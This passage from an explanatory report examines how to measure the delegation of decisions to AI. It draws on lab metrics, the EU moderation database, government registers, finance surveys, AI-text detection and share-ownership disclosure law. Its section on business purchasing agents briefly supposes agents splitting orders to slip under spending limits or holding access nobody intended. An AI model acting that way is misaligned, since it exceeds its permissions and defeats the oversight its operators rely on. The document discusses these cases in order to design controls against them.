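OpenAI came closer to measuring decisions when it sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, using another classification from Epoch AI. One phase in it, "Decide", covers choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output in August. This fits the company's statement that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because an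 agent might write thousands of lines of code for a project and then a single sentence advising the company to drop it.

The company also measured how often people intervened in the agent's work. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. If this rate falls in future, the change will be as ambiguous as a fall in the override rate.

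An example from OpenAI suggests how people can drop out of a process without anyone deciding to remove them. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with experiments. Attendance declined in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. The researchers probably got faster answers, but they had fewer conversations in which a colleague might have asked why they were running the experiment. None of OpenAI's measurements would record that loss.

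OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Its "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data cover most but not all use of coding agents. Some trends also have more than one cause. Experiments per person reached a record in August, for example, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

### What outsiders have seen

Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor figures such as the index. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a second set of figures by late November, and no outside organisation appears to have published a check of the 26%.

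The closest thing to an independent check of the index is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. It concerns how much AI speeds up research at the company, so it would not settle whether the index rates tasks correctly. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations had seen the evidence and were still uncertain how to interpret it.

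The redactions fit Chan and colleagues' point that commercial sensitivity could be a reason to share some measurements only with a few outsiders, such as auditors. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. They have some reason to, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

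### What an ordinary firm could copy

Most firms don't train AI models, but many will soon have software agents that order goods, answer customers or issue refunds. For example, a building supplies wholesaler with five software purchasing agents could start with a one-page list of what each agent is permitted to do.

| Action | What an agent may do alone | Who approves the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Order from an existing supplier | Up to €500 an order and €2,000 a day | Purchasing clerk |
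| Add a new supplier | Nothing | Purchasing manager |
| Offer a customer a discount | Up to 5% | Sales manager |
| Refuse a customer credit | Nothing | Credit controller |
| Change an agent's limits | Nothing | Finance director |

The spending limits protect the firm and also give it an upper bound on unsupervised AI spending, one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. For example, five agents with a daily limit of €2,000 each can commit at most €3.65 million a year. The firm can calculate this maximum before the agents buy anything and update it as soon as a limit changes.

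The limits have to apply to the full value of a commitment. An agent that signs a three-year contract at €400 a month stays below the €500 limit on the first payment but commits the firm to €14,400. An agent could also split a €1,500 purchase into three orders, so the firm should add up orders to the same supplier before it applies the limit.

The firm would next log each order's value, which system proposed it, who approved it and which rule on the permission list applied. Suppose that in one year agents placed 16,000 orders alone, worth €2.4 million. Staff approved another 3,000 that agents had proposed, worth €6 million, and placed 1,000 without AI, worth €10 million. Agents then made 80% of the purchasing decisions alone, but these accounted for only 13% of the spending.

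Comparing the logs with the permission list would show whether staff follow the list. If the firm added 60 suppliers during the year and the purchasing manager approved 52, eight were added without the manager's approval. The manager may have been on holiday, or an AI agent may have had access that nobody intended. Either explanation is worth finding, and the firm could not find it from the list or the logs alone.

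The firm could add a shorter version of Chan and colleagues' survey to its approval records. When approving an order, a clerk would record whether AI had chosen the supplier and whether the clerk changed anything. Clerks asked about every order would soon tick the boxes automatically, so the firm might ask only about orders above €10,000 and a random 5% of the rest.

Some work leaves no structured record, such as complaints that staff and agents settle by email. The firm could use AI to classify this work, as Anthropic has done. One Anthropic analysis, which the company describes as privacy-preserving, covered about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A wholesaler would need far fewer records. If the classifications were right, a random sample of 1,000 complaints would give AI's share to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. To check the classifications,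 two employees could label 100 of the complaints without seeing the AI's answers.

The capital share would be less useful here. If a department with a payroll of €2 million replaced half its staff with AI services costing €50,000, AI would still account for less than 5% of its costs. The number of people who still take part in decisions would show the change much better, and the payroll office already has that number.

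All these records miss AI that staff use on their own initiative. A buyer who pastes three quotes into a chatbot on her phone and orders from the supplier it recommends will appear in the logs as having decided without AI. An anonymous survey could give the firm a rough idea of how common this is, unless a recent threat of dismissal has made staff afraid to admit it.

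## Gathering the data across governments and the economy

A firm can check its own logs, but anyone who wants to know how much a whole industry or government has delegated to AI must rely on what organisations file, publish or report in surveys. Only one of the four main kinds of source records individual decisions.

| Source | What it counts | Who supplies the data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
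| The EU's content moderation database | Decisions to restrict what people post or sell | Online platforms | Decisions to leave content alone |
| Public registers | AI systems or uses | Government bodies | How many decisions each system makes |
| Official surveys | Firms, or their uses of AI | Firms | How many decisions AI makes, and how much they matter |
| Detection of AI-written text | Passages that look machine-written | Outside researchers | Who made the decision that the text describes |

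### A record of each moderation decision

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a decision share than any other law discussed here. When a platform removes a post, suspends an account or otherwise restricts what someone has published, Article 17 requires it to send that person a *statement of reasons*. Under Article 24(5), the statements also go into a public database run by the European Commission (*Trading nuance for scale?*, 2025).

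*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes two fields on automation that appear in every statement. One records whether automated tools found the content, and the other records whether the decision to restrict it was not, partially or fully automated. If software flags a video and a moderator watches it before taking it down, the platform should answer "yes" in the first field and "not automated" or "partially automated" in the second. Users learn how the platform handled their case, and researchers can add up the answers.

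The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows that 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements in the six months to early September 2026, and that 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

That percentage depends heavily on online shopping. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent dashboard that totals the raw files by month, platform and type of automation, shows Google Shopping delisting hundreds of millions of products a month. At 200 million a month, these delistings would make up nearly a third of all statements. If Google changed how it labels them, the 43% could move by many percentage points even if no platform changed how it moderates what people write.

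Figures for single platforms are more useful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed all 630 million statements that the EU's eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table covers five of these platforms. The other three, YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn, fall between TikTok and X.

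| Platform | Statements filed | Automation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost all not automated |

Much of this variation probably comes from how companies fill in the form. Platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals that should match the database. Facebook's and Instagram's reports describe extensive automated moderation, yet both platforms marked no statement as fully automated. Pinterest reports very high levels of solely automated moderation but labelled nearly all its decisions "partially automated". Pinterest and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filed 64% of the 630 million statements, so whether most moderation on these eight platforms counts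 as fully automated depends mainly on which label these two companies choose.

X's filings are the least believable. The company reported taking nearly 21 million actions on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, but the database has no statements for them. It filed only about 220,000 statements, all on illegal content. It marked almost all of these as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because nearly every decision came on the same day the content was created.

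TikTok's 91% is easier to believe, because its reports show a similar proportion for the actions it takes on its own initiative. But it reported 259 million of these actions and filed statements for only 169 million. The fully automated share could be anywhere from about 60%, if people made all of the missing 90 million decisions, to 94%, if software made them all. LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube each reported more than 25 times as many such actions as they filed statements for, excluding YouTube's advertisements.

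Earlier studies found the same problems. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the first 100 days of filings, found that X's filings were the most inconsistent among the eight platforms. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) described the same contradiction between reports and database entries for X, Facebook and Instagram.

In July 2025 the Commission introduced a common template for the reports, starting with those for the second half of that year. Platforms are also asked to report how accurate their automated tools are in each official EU language. Only four of the eight platforms gave figures by language, and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, which means that its tools caught about half of the violations they should have caught. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for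 advertisements. The gap suggests that YouTube's teams were measuring different things.

Platforms interpret the three automation labels differently, which is part of the problem, and Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the labels more precisely. On the ladder of six roles, "partially automated" could cover anything from filtering options to deciding subject to a veto. The researchers also want software to check each report against the template before publication. This would catch platforms that give figures by country when the template asks for languages, but it would miss false "not automated" labels. Someone has to look at the platform's own logs to detect those.

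Even perfect filings would omit decisions to leave content alone, because platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. Suppose software removes 800,000 posts by itself, while moderators examine another million and remove 200,000 of them. The platform files a million statements, 80% of them fully automated. But counting all million of the moderators' decisions brings the total to 1.8 million and the software's share down to 44%. Counting every post that the software scanned and left up would push its share towards 100%. The database also doesn't record how software ranks ordinary posts, which is a form of agenda control and probably affects more people than removals do.

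The two fields, like the legal tests for automated decisions, do not distinguish AI from simpler software such as a banned-word filter. Statements also reach the database late. TikTok's arrived a median of 18 days after the decision and X's a median of 31. A month's delay matters little to a researcher following a trend over years, but it would matter to someone investigating moderation in the last week of an election campaign.

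### Registers of systems

Registers cover far more kinds of decision than the EU database, but they list systems rather than decisions. One large register is the US federal inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles each year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at roughly 2,133, which would make the rise 69%. The 1,757 figure may leave out agencies that filed late.

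Either rise would be a poor measure of delegation. The news site FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventory at the Brookings Institution, whether the increase reflected better reporting or new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she said. NASA listed 425 uses, compared with about 18 a year earlier. That accounts for more than a fifth of the total increase from 1,757. NASA is unlikely to have delegated 24 times as much in one year, and may have counted more thoroughly.

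The total includes many systems that decide nothing yet, because most of the listed uses are pilots or have not been deployed. It also leaves out some of the most common tools. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to report every use of ordinary commercial software, so agencies only certify that such uses exist, though they must still list any high-impact use. If 20,000 officials draft letters and memos with the same commercial chatbot, their agency may not have to list it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

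Compliance has been uneven. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies. It told 15 of them to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. FedScoop still found substantial differences in how agencies disclosed high-impact uses in 2025.

Even a complete register of AI systems lacks the decision counts needed to calculate the share of decisions made by AI, and its number of entries can mislead. Suppose a pensions agency uses one AI system to decide two million claims a year, and a museum service uses 40 systems to write captions for photographs. The register would have one entry for the agency and 40 for the museum service. If the agency then replaced its system with separate ones for old-age, disability and widows' pensions, it would have three entries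 instead of one, even if AI decided the same claims. The UK's algorithmic transparency records and the Dutch algorithm register describe individual tools, so counting their entries has the same weakness.

Public bodies could fix much of this by adding to each entry how many decisions the system made or shaped last year and how many decisions of the same kind staff made without it. The pensions agency probably has both numbers already, since it has to pay the claims. In the meantime, a register is more useful as a list of systems to investigate than as a statistic. An auditor could pick 50 deployed systems from it at random and ask to see their records.

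### Official surveys

Surveys can reach private firms, which registers do not cover. The most relevant is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. The 118 responding firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

Those are percentages of uses, which vary nearly as much as the entries in a register. The imaginary bank uses one AI system to block two million card payments a year. The survey would count that system as one use, the same as a tool that sorts the bank's post. The survey did ask firms how much each use mattered, and they rated 62% of uses as low and 16% as high. Cross-tabulating those ratings with the level of autonomy would show whether the autonomous 2% were important.

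The two regulators published a new edition on 26 October 2026. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms took part and 105 answered the full questionnaire, including its questions about AI agents. Of those 105 firms:

- 80% used agents to support decisions
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within set rules
- 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions
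- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

A firm could belong to several of these groups.

The 2% figures in the two editions measure different things. The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses of every type, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, covers only agents, and represents about two companies. Delegation in British finance could therefore have risen or fallen sharply over those two years even though both figures are 2%. The regulators also caution against directly comparing the overall adoption rates, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, because the respondents and the questions changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

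It would also help to know which two companies make up the 2%. The survey counts each firm once, so they could be two small brokers or two of the country's biggest banks. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of the highly material ones.

The 46% is probably more important for measuring delegation than the 2% that news reports concentrated on. An agent that acts within set rules makes decisions without asking anyone, as the wholesaler's purchasing agents do for orders below €500. Whether those decisions matter depends on the rules. So far the firms seem cautious about the most sensitive decisions. Counting plans for the next year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. But 16%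 already used agents for automated messages to customers, and planned deployments would bring that to 34%.

Questions about agents also miss older kinds of AI. Gradient boosting, a statistical technique that lenders often use to score applicants, was the most common type of model in the survey in 2024, at 32% of uses. A lender can use such a model to reject loan applications automatically, even though the model is not an agent.

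The US Census Bureau's business survey covers much more of the economy, but it asks firms whether they use AI. A bakery that writes its menu with a chatbot and a lender that lets AI refuse loans would both answer yes. A rising percentage of yes answers therefore shows that AI use is spreading, but not whether firms are delegating more decisions to it.

A statistical office could learn more by asking about one familiar decision. It might ask how many job applications a firm rejected last month, and how many of those nobody had read. Firms would sometimes have to guess, and the ICO's findings on recruitment tools suggest they would probably guess too low. Asking the same firms the same question every year would still show a trend, and a few visits to check recruitment records would show how large the error was.

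### Looking for AI in published documents

The remaining method needs no cooperation from the organisation under study. Companies and governments publish a lot of text, and researchers can estimate how much of it AI wrote. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) compares this to how the economist Armen Alchian used share prices in 1954 to infer that the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb was lithium.

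The researchers collected 3,068 documents from ten sources connected to the US and Chinese governments. Documents from 2021 served as a baseline, because hardly anyone could have used a language model to write them. The rest dated from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages, classified each passage as AI-written or not, and returned the fraction of the document that it flagged. The researchers averaged these fractions for each source.

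All ten sources scored near zero in 2021, which suggests that the detector rarely gives false positives on this kind of writing. By 2026 the average was 7% for the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%). These intervals overlap almost completely, so the study does not show that Chinese officials use AI more than American officials do. Four of the ten sources had a statistically significant signal. The table gives the two highest-scoring American sources, two of the highest-scoring Chinese ones, and the two American sources closest to AI policy.

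| Source | Text flagged in 2026 | 95% interval | Documents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 13% | 7–19% | 100 |
| China's science ministry | 11% | 2–21% | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4–17% | 35 |
| News from DARPA, the US defence research agency | 8% | 0–20% | 13 |
| US Federal Register, documents that mention AI | No signal | – | 86 |
| White House science office | No signal | – | 5 |

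The Chinese internet regulator writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, while the American sources with high scores mostly publish essays and accounts of finished research. Atkinson and O'Bryan therefore suggest that AI-assisted writing appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. The White House evidence for the American side of this comparison is thin, because an office that used AI in a third of its news releases would still produce five in a row without any about 13% of the time. The 86 Federal Register documents are much better evidence.

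Pangram's maker helped fund the study. Independent evaluations rate Pangram as the strongest commercial detector, but few have tested how well it works on Chinese text, which matters for any comparison between the two countries.

A correction for the detector's mistakes is straightforward if they are known. Suppose it flags a fraction p of an office's documents, wrongly flags a fraction f of those that people wrote, and catches a fraction s of those that AI wrote. The true share of AI-written documents is then

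(p − f) / (s − f).

If a detector flags 15% of documents and wrongly flags 2.5% of human-written ones, the true share written by AI is 12.8% if the detector catches all AI-written documents and 26.3% if it catches half. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate by running the detector on documents from before language models existed. They have no comparable collection for measuring the share of AI-written documents it catches, which can fall whenever a new model writes differently or staff edit its drafts more heavily. These estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least where the old documents resemble the new ones.

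Company documents show a similar rise that began earlier. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined press releases on three large distribution sites. Before ChatGPT launched, the estimated share of AI-modified text was around 2% to 3%, and all of this was false positives. The share began to climb about two quarters after the launch and levelled off near 15% on two of the sites. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites estimates for late 2024 of up to 24% for corporate press releases and 18% for consumers' complaints about financial services. These figures are now almost two years old, and the plateau may not have lasted.

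At best, these percentages measure drafting, which is one of the six roles for AI, rather than the share of decisions delegated to it. A detector will flag an announcement that a press officer wrote with AI, even if a cabinet decided the policy. It will find nothing in a speech that a minister wrote herself after choosing from three options shortlisted by an AI system. An essay in *Military Review* isn't an Army decision, and the drafting that matters most is in internal policy memos, which governments rarely publish.

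The method is still useful for studying institutions that official disclosure does not cover. Both of the high-scoring American sources belong to the Department of Defense, which does not have to contribute to the federal inventory. Journalists, academics or another country's government could run the same analysis without the Pentagon's cooperation. But officials who know about the monitoring can evade it, for example by paraphrasing what the AI wrote.

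Atkinson and O'Bryan propose repeating the analysis every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules registered in advance. They would treat a rise in a source's score as a reason to investigate further through interviews or purchasing records, and they warn against accusing anyone based on a single document. If the Chinese internet regulator's score doubled next year, researchers would have good reason to ask how its officials now write rules, but not to claim that AI had written any particular rule.

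## How share-ownership disclosure works, and which parts could carry over to AI

An institution that has gathered this data still needs a rule for when to report it. In the United States, anyone whose purchase takes them above 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within days, even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. The rule addresses gradual shifts in power over a company, which resemble the gradual delegation of decisions to AI. But lawmakers designed it for people who buy shares, and some parts transfer to AI much better than others.

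### The parts of the 5% rule

Suppose a fund buys 6% of a company's voting shares on a Monday. The fund has five business days to file a statement called Schedule 13D, under the rule reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 13D-G*. The deadline is the following Monday, because the days are counted from the trade, not the payment, according to SEC staff guidance (2017, last updated 17 November 2026). The percentage refers to one *class* of shares, meaning shares with the same rights. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) explains that the rule generally covers only voting classes registered with the regulator.

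The fund must disclose its name, address and place of organisation, the size of its stake, and whether it has sole or shared power over the shares, according to *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act*, a primer by the law firm Hodgson Russ. If the fund is a partnership, it must also give details of the people who control it. A fund that raised its money specifically to campaign at one company must name its investors too.

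The holder also has to state its purpose. The SEC guidance describes a 6% holder that reported having no plans for the company, then decided to take it private and hired an investment bank to work out the terms. The holder must correct its statement at that point, even if it has not yet spoken to the company's management.

Holders can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and often have more time to file it, but only if they hold the shares with neither the purpose nor the effect of changing or influencing control of the company.

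| Holder | First filing | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who does not qualify for the shorter form | Five business days after passing 5% | Two business days after a material change |
| Passive investor with less than 20% | Five business days after passing 5% | 45 days after a quarter with a material change, sooner for some changes above 10% |
| Passive bank, insurer, fund manager or similar institution | 45 days after the quarter in which it passes 5% | 45 days after a quarter with a material change, sooner for some changes above 10% |

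For the longer form, buying or selling 1% or more of the class always counts as material under *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G* in the eCFR, the federal government's online rulebook. A smaller change may also count, depending on the circumstances.

Under eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner*, an owner of a share for disclosure purposes is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell it, or to direct someone else to do so, whether or not they hold legal title. That power can be indirect and can come from a contract, an understanding or a relationship. A person also counts as an owner of shares they have the right to acquire within 60 days. If an investor hands all voting and trading to an adviser, the adviser becomes an owner, and the investor remains one if they can take that authority back within 60 days. A standard swap that pays out in cash as the share price moves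 does not make its buyer an owner, because it gives the buyer no votes. It may do so if the buyer uses it to tell the other party how to vote.

Finally, holders who act together must add up their shares. Three funds with 2% each could otherwise control 6% of the votes without anyone filing. A group forms when two or more people agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In one of the SEC staff's examples, major shareholders form a group by jointly hiring an adviser to talk the company out of a planned share offering. Investors do not form a group merely by negotiating the terms of a share sale together, if each decides separately whether to buy.

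A passive investor that joins a group can lose the right to file the shorter form. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Letter to SEC on investor group status*, every member of the group has to qualify for that form, so an index fund that forms a group with an activist must file the longer one even if the activist owns less than 5%.

### The UK register of people with significant control

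The UK combines a higher threshold with a test of influence that requires no shares. According to *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy, 2021), a company must report to the register anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, or who has the power to appoint or remove a majority of its board. A founder who has sold all but 10% of her shares but kept the right to choose most of the directors would therefore appear on the register.

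The US and UK systems differ in two other ways that matter for AI. In the US the shareholder files, while in the UK the company reports who controls it and confirms the information at least once a year. The UK register also gives shareholdings in broad bands: 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and 75% or more. Bands would suit uncertain estimates. The imaginary benefits agency, whose effective share by count was between 82% and 92%, could truthfully report the top band. Its share by money was between 37% and 52%, so it would have to report two bands.

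Even with millions of filings, researchers have to infer who ultimately controls a company, because control often runs through a chain of other companies. Polovnikov and colleagues multiply the stakes along the chain, so a person with 60% of one firm that owns 60% of another gets 36% of the second. They then discount longer chains by a factor that the analyst chooses. With a factor of one half, the 36% becomes 18%, even though this person can outvote everyone else at both firms. The method addresses this by ranking possible controllers rather than treating the percentage as a measure of control, and in a test it found more than 96% of the known controlling entities. Anyone tracing AI's influence from a supplier's model through a scoring tool to a clerk's decision would probably find that multiplied percentages understate it in the same way.

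### What a fixed threshold achieves

The US rule gives other people time to react. The SEC shortened the disclosure deadline from ten days to five business days. Gary Gensler, its chair at the time, said that the public should not have to wait ten days to learn of an attempt to influence control of a company (quoted in Berman Tabacco, *SEC Adopts New Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2024). The 5% threshold is deliberately set at a level where a holder can rarely decide anything alone and the outcome is still open.

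The duty also applies without proof of harm or intent, so a regulator only needs to establish the size of the holding. In another of the SEC staff's examples, a customer told a broker to buy no more than 4.9% of a company, and the broker bought more than 5% by mistake. The customer still has to file, despite refusing to pay for the extra shares and ordering the broker to sell them.

The size of a shareholding does not always reflect the holder's influence, however. Hipkins, in *Invigorating Corporate Democracy*, describes how the hedge fund Engine No. 1 got three directors elected to ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with less than 0.02% of the shares. The fund proposed the candidates, and the big institutional investors supplied the votes. Its stake was hundreds of times smaller than the stake that triggers a filing. In the terms used for AI, the fund had a great deal of agenda control despite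 having almost no share of the decision.

### A trigger needs something to count

A listed company has a known number of identical votes, so 5% of them carries the same weight on every question put to shareholders. Decisions differ in importance. An AI system that makes 5% of an employer's decisions might make all of the dismissals and nothing else, or it might approve one in 20 stationery orders. A better denominator would help with the comparison between years, but it would not make dismissals and stationery orders interchangeable. A single institution-wide percentage therefore cannot work as 5% does for shares.

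Thresholds could still work, because the share-ownership rule itself applies within a class of shares. A regulator could treat each kind of decision as its own class. If AI decided all 50 of an employer's dismissals, its share of that class would be 100%. The regulator would have to define the classes, because an employer could combine those dismissals with 10,000 leave requests approved by managers in a class called "personnel decisions", which would reduce AI's share to about 0.5%. Decisions of the same kind can also differ in size, so a class could be divided into size bands.

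Share-ownership rules also cover cases where a holder's percentage rises because the total number of shares falls. A holder with 48 million of a company's 1 billion shares has 4.8%. If the company buys back 50 million shares, and these no longer count toward the total, the holder has 5.05% and has crossed the 5% threshold without buying anything. The SEC guidance requires the holder to file, but allows the shorter form if the holder had no influence over the buyback. An institution could cross a threshold in the same way if its staff made fewer decisions while its AI systems made as many as before. It should have to report that too, because people have lost part of their role, but it could hardly claim that the change was outside its control.

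### Power transfers well, and a holder does not

The definition of ownership is probably the most useful part to borrow. It counts anyone who can direct how shares are voted as an owner, even if someone else holds the shares on paper. A similar definition for AI would include recommendations that staff approve without scrutiny. The institution would have to test how often that happens, whereas a shareholder's power is usually written in a contract.

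Voting power counts even if the holder never votes. By the same logic, an AI agent's authority to make payments would count from the day the institution adds it to the permission list, not from the first payment.

The 60-day rule needs more adjustment for AI. Most institutions could cancel an AI contract or switch off a system within 60 days, so they formally keep all their power. That alone would not prevent disclosure, because share law lets two parties count as owners of the same vote. But Moon and Boudreaux's question, whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, is a better test for AI than a contractual right. A regulator could ask whether the organisation could do so within 60 days.

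Identity is harder to carry over, because an AI system isn't a legal holder. It owns nothing, has no address and cannot sign a form, so it can't be the one required to file. The UK model avoids this problem by having the company report who controls it, and an institution could likewise report on the AI systems it uses.

Suppose a lender buys a scoring model from a supplier that also sets the score below which applicants are refused, and can change it overnight. The supplier shares the power to direct the lender's decisions, much as an adviser does when it votes a client's shares. A useful disclosure would identify the supplier, the model, who writes the system's instructions and who can raise its limits. The SEC's requirement to identify the people behind a partnership is a reasonable precedent.

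### Purpose, and what would count as passive

Schedule 13D is designed for shareholders who have a purpose to disclose, but delegation to AI may happen without anyone intending it, for example when clerks gradually stop reading the files because the system is usually right. Asking what the AI system intends would not help, because nobody can reliably check the answer. A disclosure duty that depended on proving a purpose would therefore miss many of the cases that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

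But the institution does have plans, and it can report them. If the benefits agency has set a date for removing staff confirmation from new claims, it is in much the same position as the shareholder who has hired an investment bank. The agency should disclose the plan when it adopts it. Where there is no plan, a regulator can rely on effect instead, because the test for the shorter form covers effect as well as purpose.

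That test would also have to determine which AI systems qualify for a lighter form. According to SEC staff, a shareholder who explains its views to management can generally still use the shorter form, but one who applies pressure, for instance by threatening to vote against directors unless they change a policy, may be ineligible. AI that only informs, drafts or recommends might seem to qualify for the lighter form on the same basis as a shareholder who only explains its views.

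But pressure is the wrong test for AI. In the Anthropic trial, the coding agent swayed most of the participants' analytical choices even though it had no votes to threaten anyone with. An institution could instead qualify for the lighter form by showing that its staff catch most planted errors, or that the order in which a system presents options barely affects what people choose. Institutions without such evidence would file the longer form. Some would find testing more expensive than filing it, and could reasonably choose to file.

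### Deadlines for something that drifts

Some delegation to AI can be dated as precisely as a share purchase. For example, a finance director authorizes an AI agent to sign contracts, or a council passes a resolution to stop requiring a manager's signature. Five business days is enough time to report either change.

Rubber-stamping has no such date. If reviewers checked 60% of cases carefully in January and 20% in December, nobody could say which day the institution crossed a threshold. The timetable for passive institutional investors fits better. An institution using AI would estimate its rubber-stamping at the end of each quarter and have 45 days to file the estimate.

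The 1% rule for updates would also have to change, because an effective share is an estimate, whereas a shareholder knows exactly how many shares they hold. An agency that had to report every one-point change would mostly be reporting noise. Updates should be required only when the change is larger than the error in the estimate, or only for figures taken from complete logs.

### Seeing when systems act together

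Adding up delegated decisions is simple within one institution. An employer that splits its hiring tool into four products should count the decisions that all four make, just as a shareholder has to add up every holding in the same class of shares, whatever form it takes.

Percentages of decisions can't be added across institutions the way stakes in one company can, because each institution's percentage is of its own total. Three funds that each own 4% of the same company own 12% between them. If three equally large hospitals each let the same model make 4% of their admissions decisions, the model still makes 4% of the three hospitals' combined decisions. A shared model matters because it can make the same mistake at every institution that uses it at once, and its share of one hospital's decisions does not measure that risk. A regulator would need the model's share of all such decisions in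 the region or the industry, which no single institution can calculate.

It would also need evidence that systems behave alike. The test in share law is whether there is an agreement or concerted action, and the SEC has recently interpreted both broadly. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026) summarises the SEC's 7 October report on investors in Climate Action 100+, some of whom had backed the new Exxon directors. In the SEC's view, investors may form a group through an intermediary that flags votes to its members and presses those who vote differently, even if they all deny being a group.

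Two AI systems can reach the same result without an agreement or intermediary because they run on the same model, so the evidence would have to come from testing. Suppose two systems each wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims. Given the same 1,000 valid claims, they would both be wrong on about ten if their errors were independent, and on as many as 100 if they had the same weaknesses. A regulator could group systems that share a model by default, and let an institution use this kind of test to show that its system is different. Someone would need access to both systems to run the test.

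### Whether the rule is worth borrowing

The best argument for borrowing the threshold from share law is that legislators can set one without knowing where harm begins. The 5% threshold for shareholdings is a convenient level at which other people should start paying attention. A legislator could defend an AI threshold on the same grounds, even though nobody knows at what level delegation to AI becomes harmful.

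Disclosure can also take little work. A shareholder already knows what it owns, and the form is short compared with an investigation. Similarly, an institution with a permission list and decent logs could readily report the decisions its AI systems make alone. It would have to run tests before it could report the decisions people rubber-stamp, so a new duty could sensibly begin with the decisions AI makes alone.

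Filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make institutions more willing to be honest. But that neutrality is hard to maintain. The SEC closed its Exxon investigation without finding a violation, though it said it had "serious concerns" about the investors' conduct. Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC is threatening big investors that pushed ExxonMobil on climate risk* (2026) quotes a former SEC counsel, Mika Morse, who says that investors now hold back because they fear becoming targets. Hipkins argues separately that faster disclosure deters activists by cutting their profits, and proposes slower disclosure for investors who want influence but not control. Hipkins also cites scholars who consider such fears overstated.

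An AI threshold would change behaviour too. An employer just above it might bring back a manager to review applications. That would be a good result if the manager read them, but if the manager only clicked "approve", it would be worse than having no rule, because the figures would hide the delegation. For the threshold to work, rubber-stamped decisions must therefore be counted.

The most serious remaining objection is that a company's own managers are the ones delegating to AI, so they don't need a filing to alert them. The customers, employees or claimants who might want a warning usually have no vote. By contrast, when a fund buys 6% of a company, its filing alerts managers and other shareholders, who may have every reason to read it closely and resist. Disclosing AI delegation could still be useful, since the UK register also relies on companies to report on themselves. But no one could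 count on a rival to spot a false filing, as they sometimes can with share ownership.

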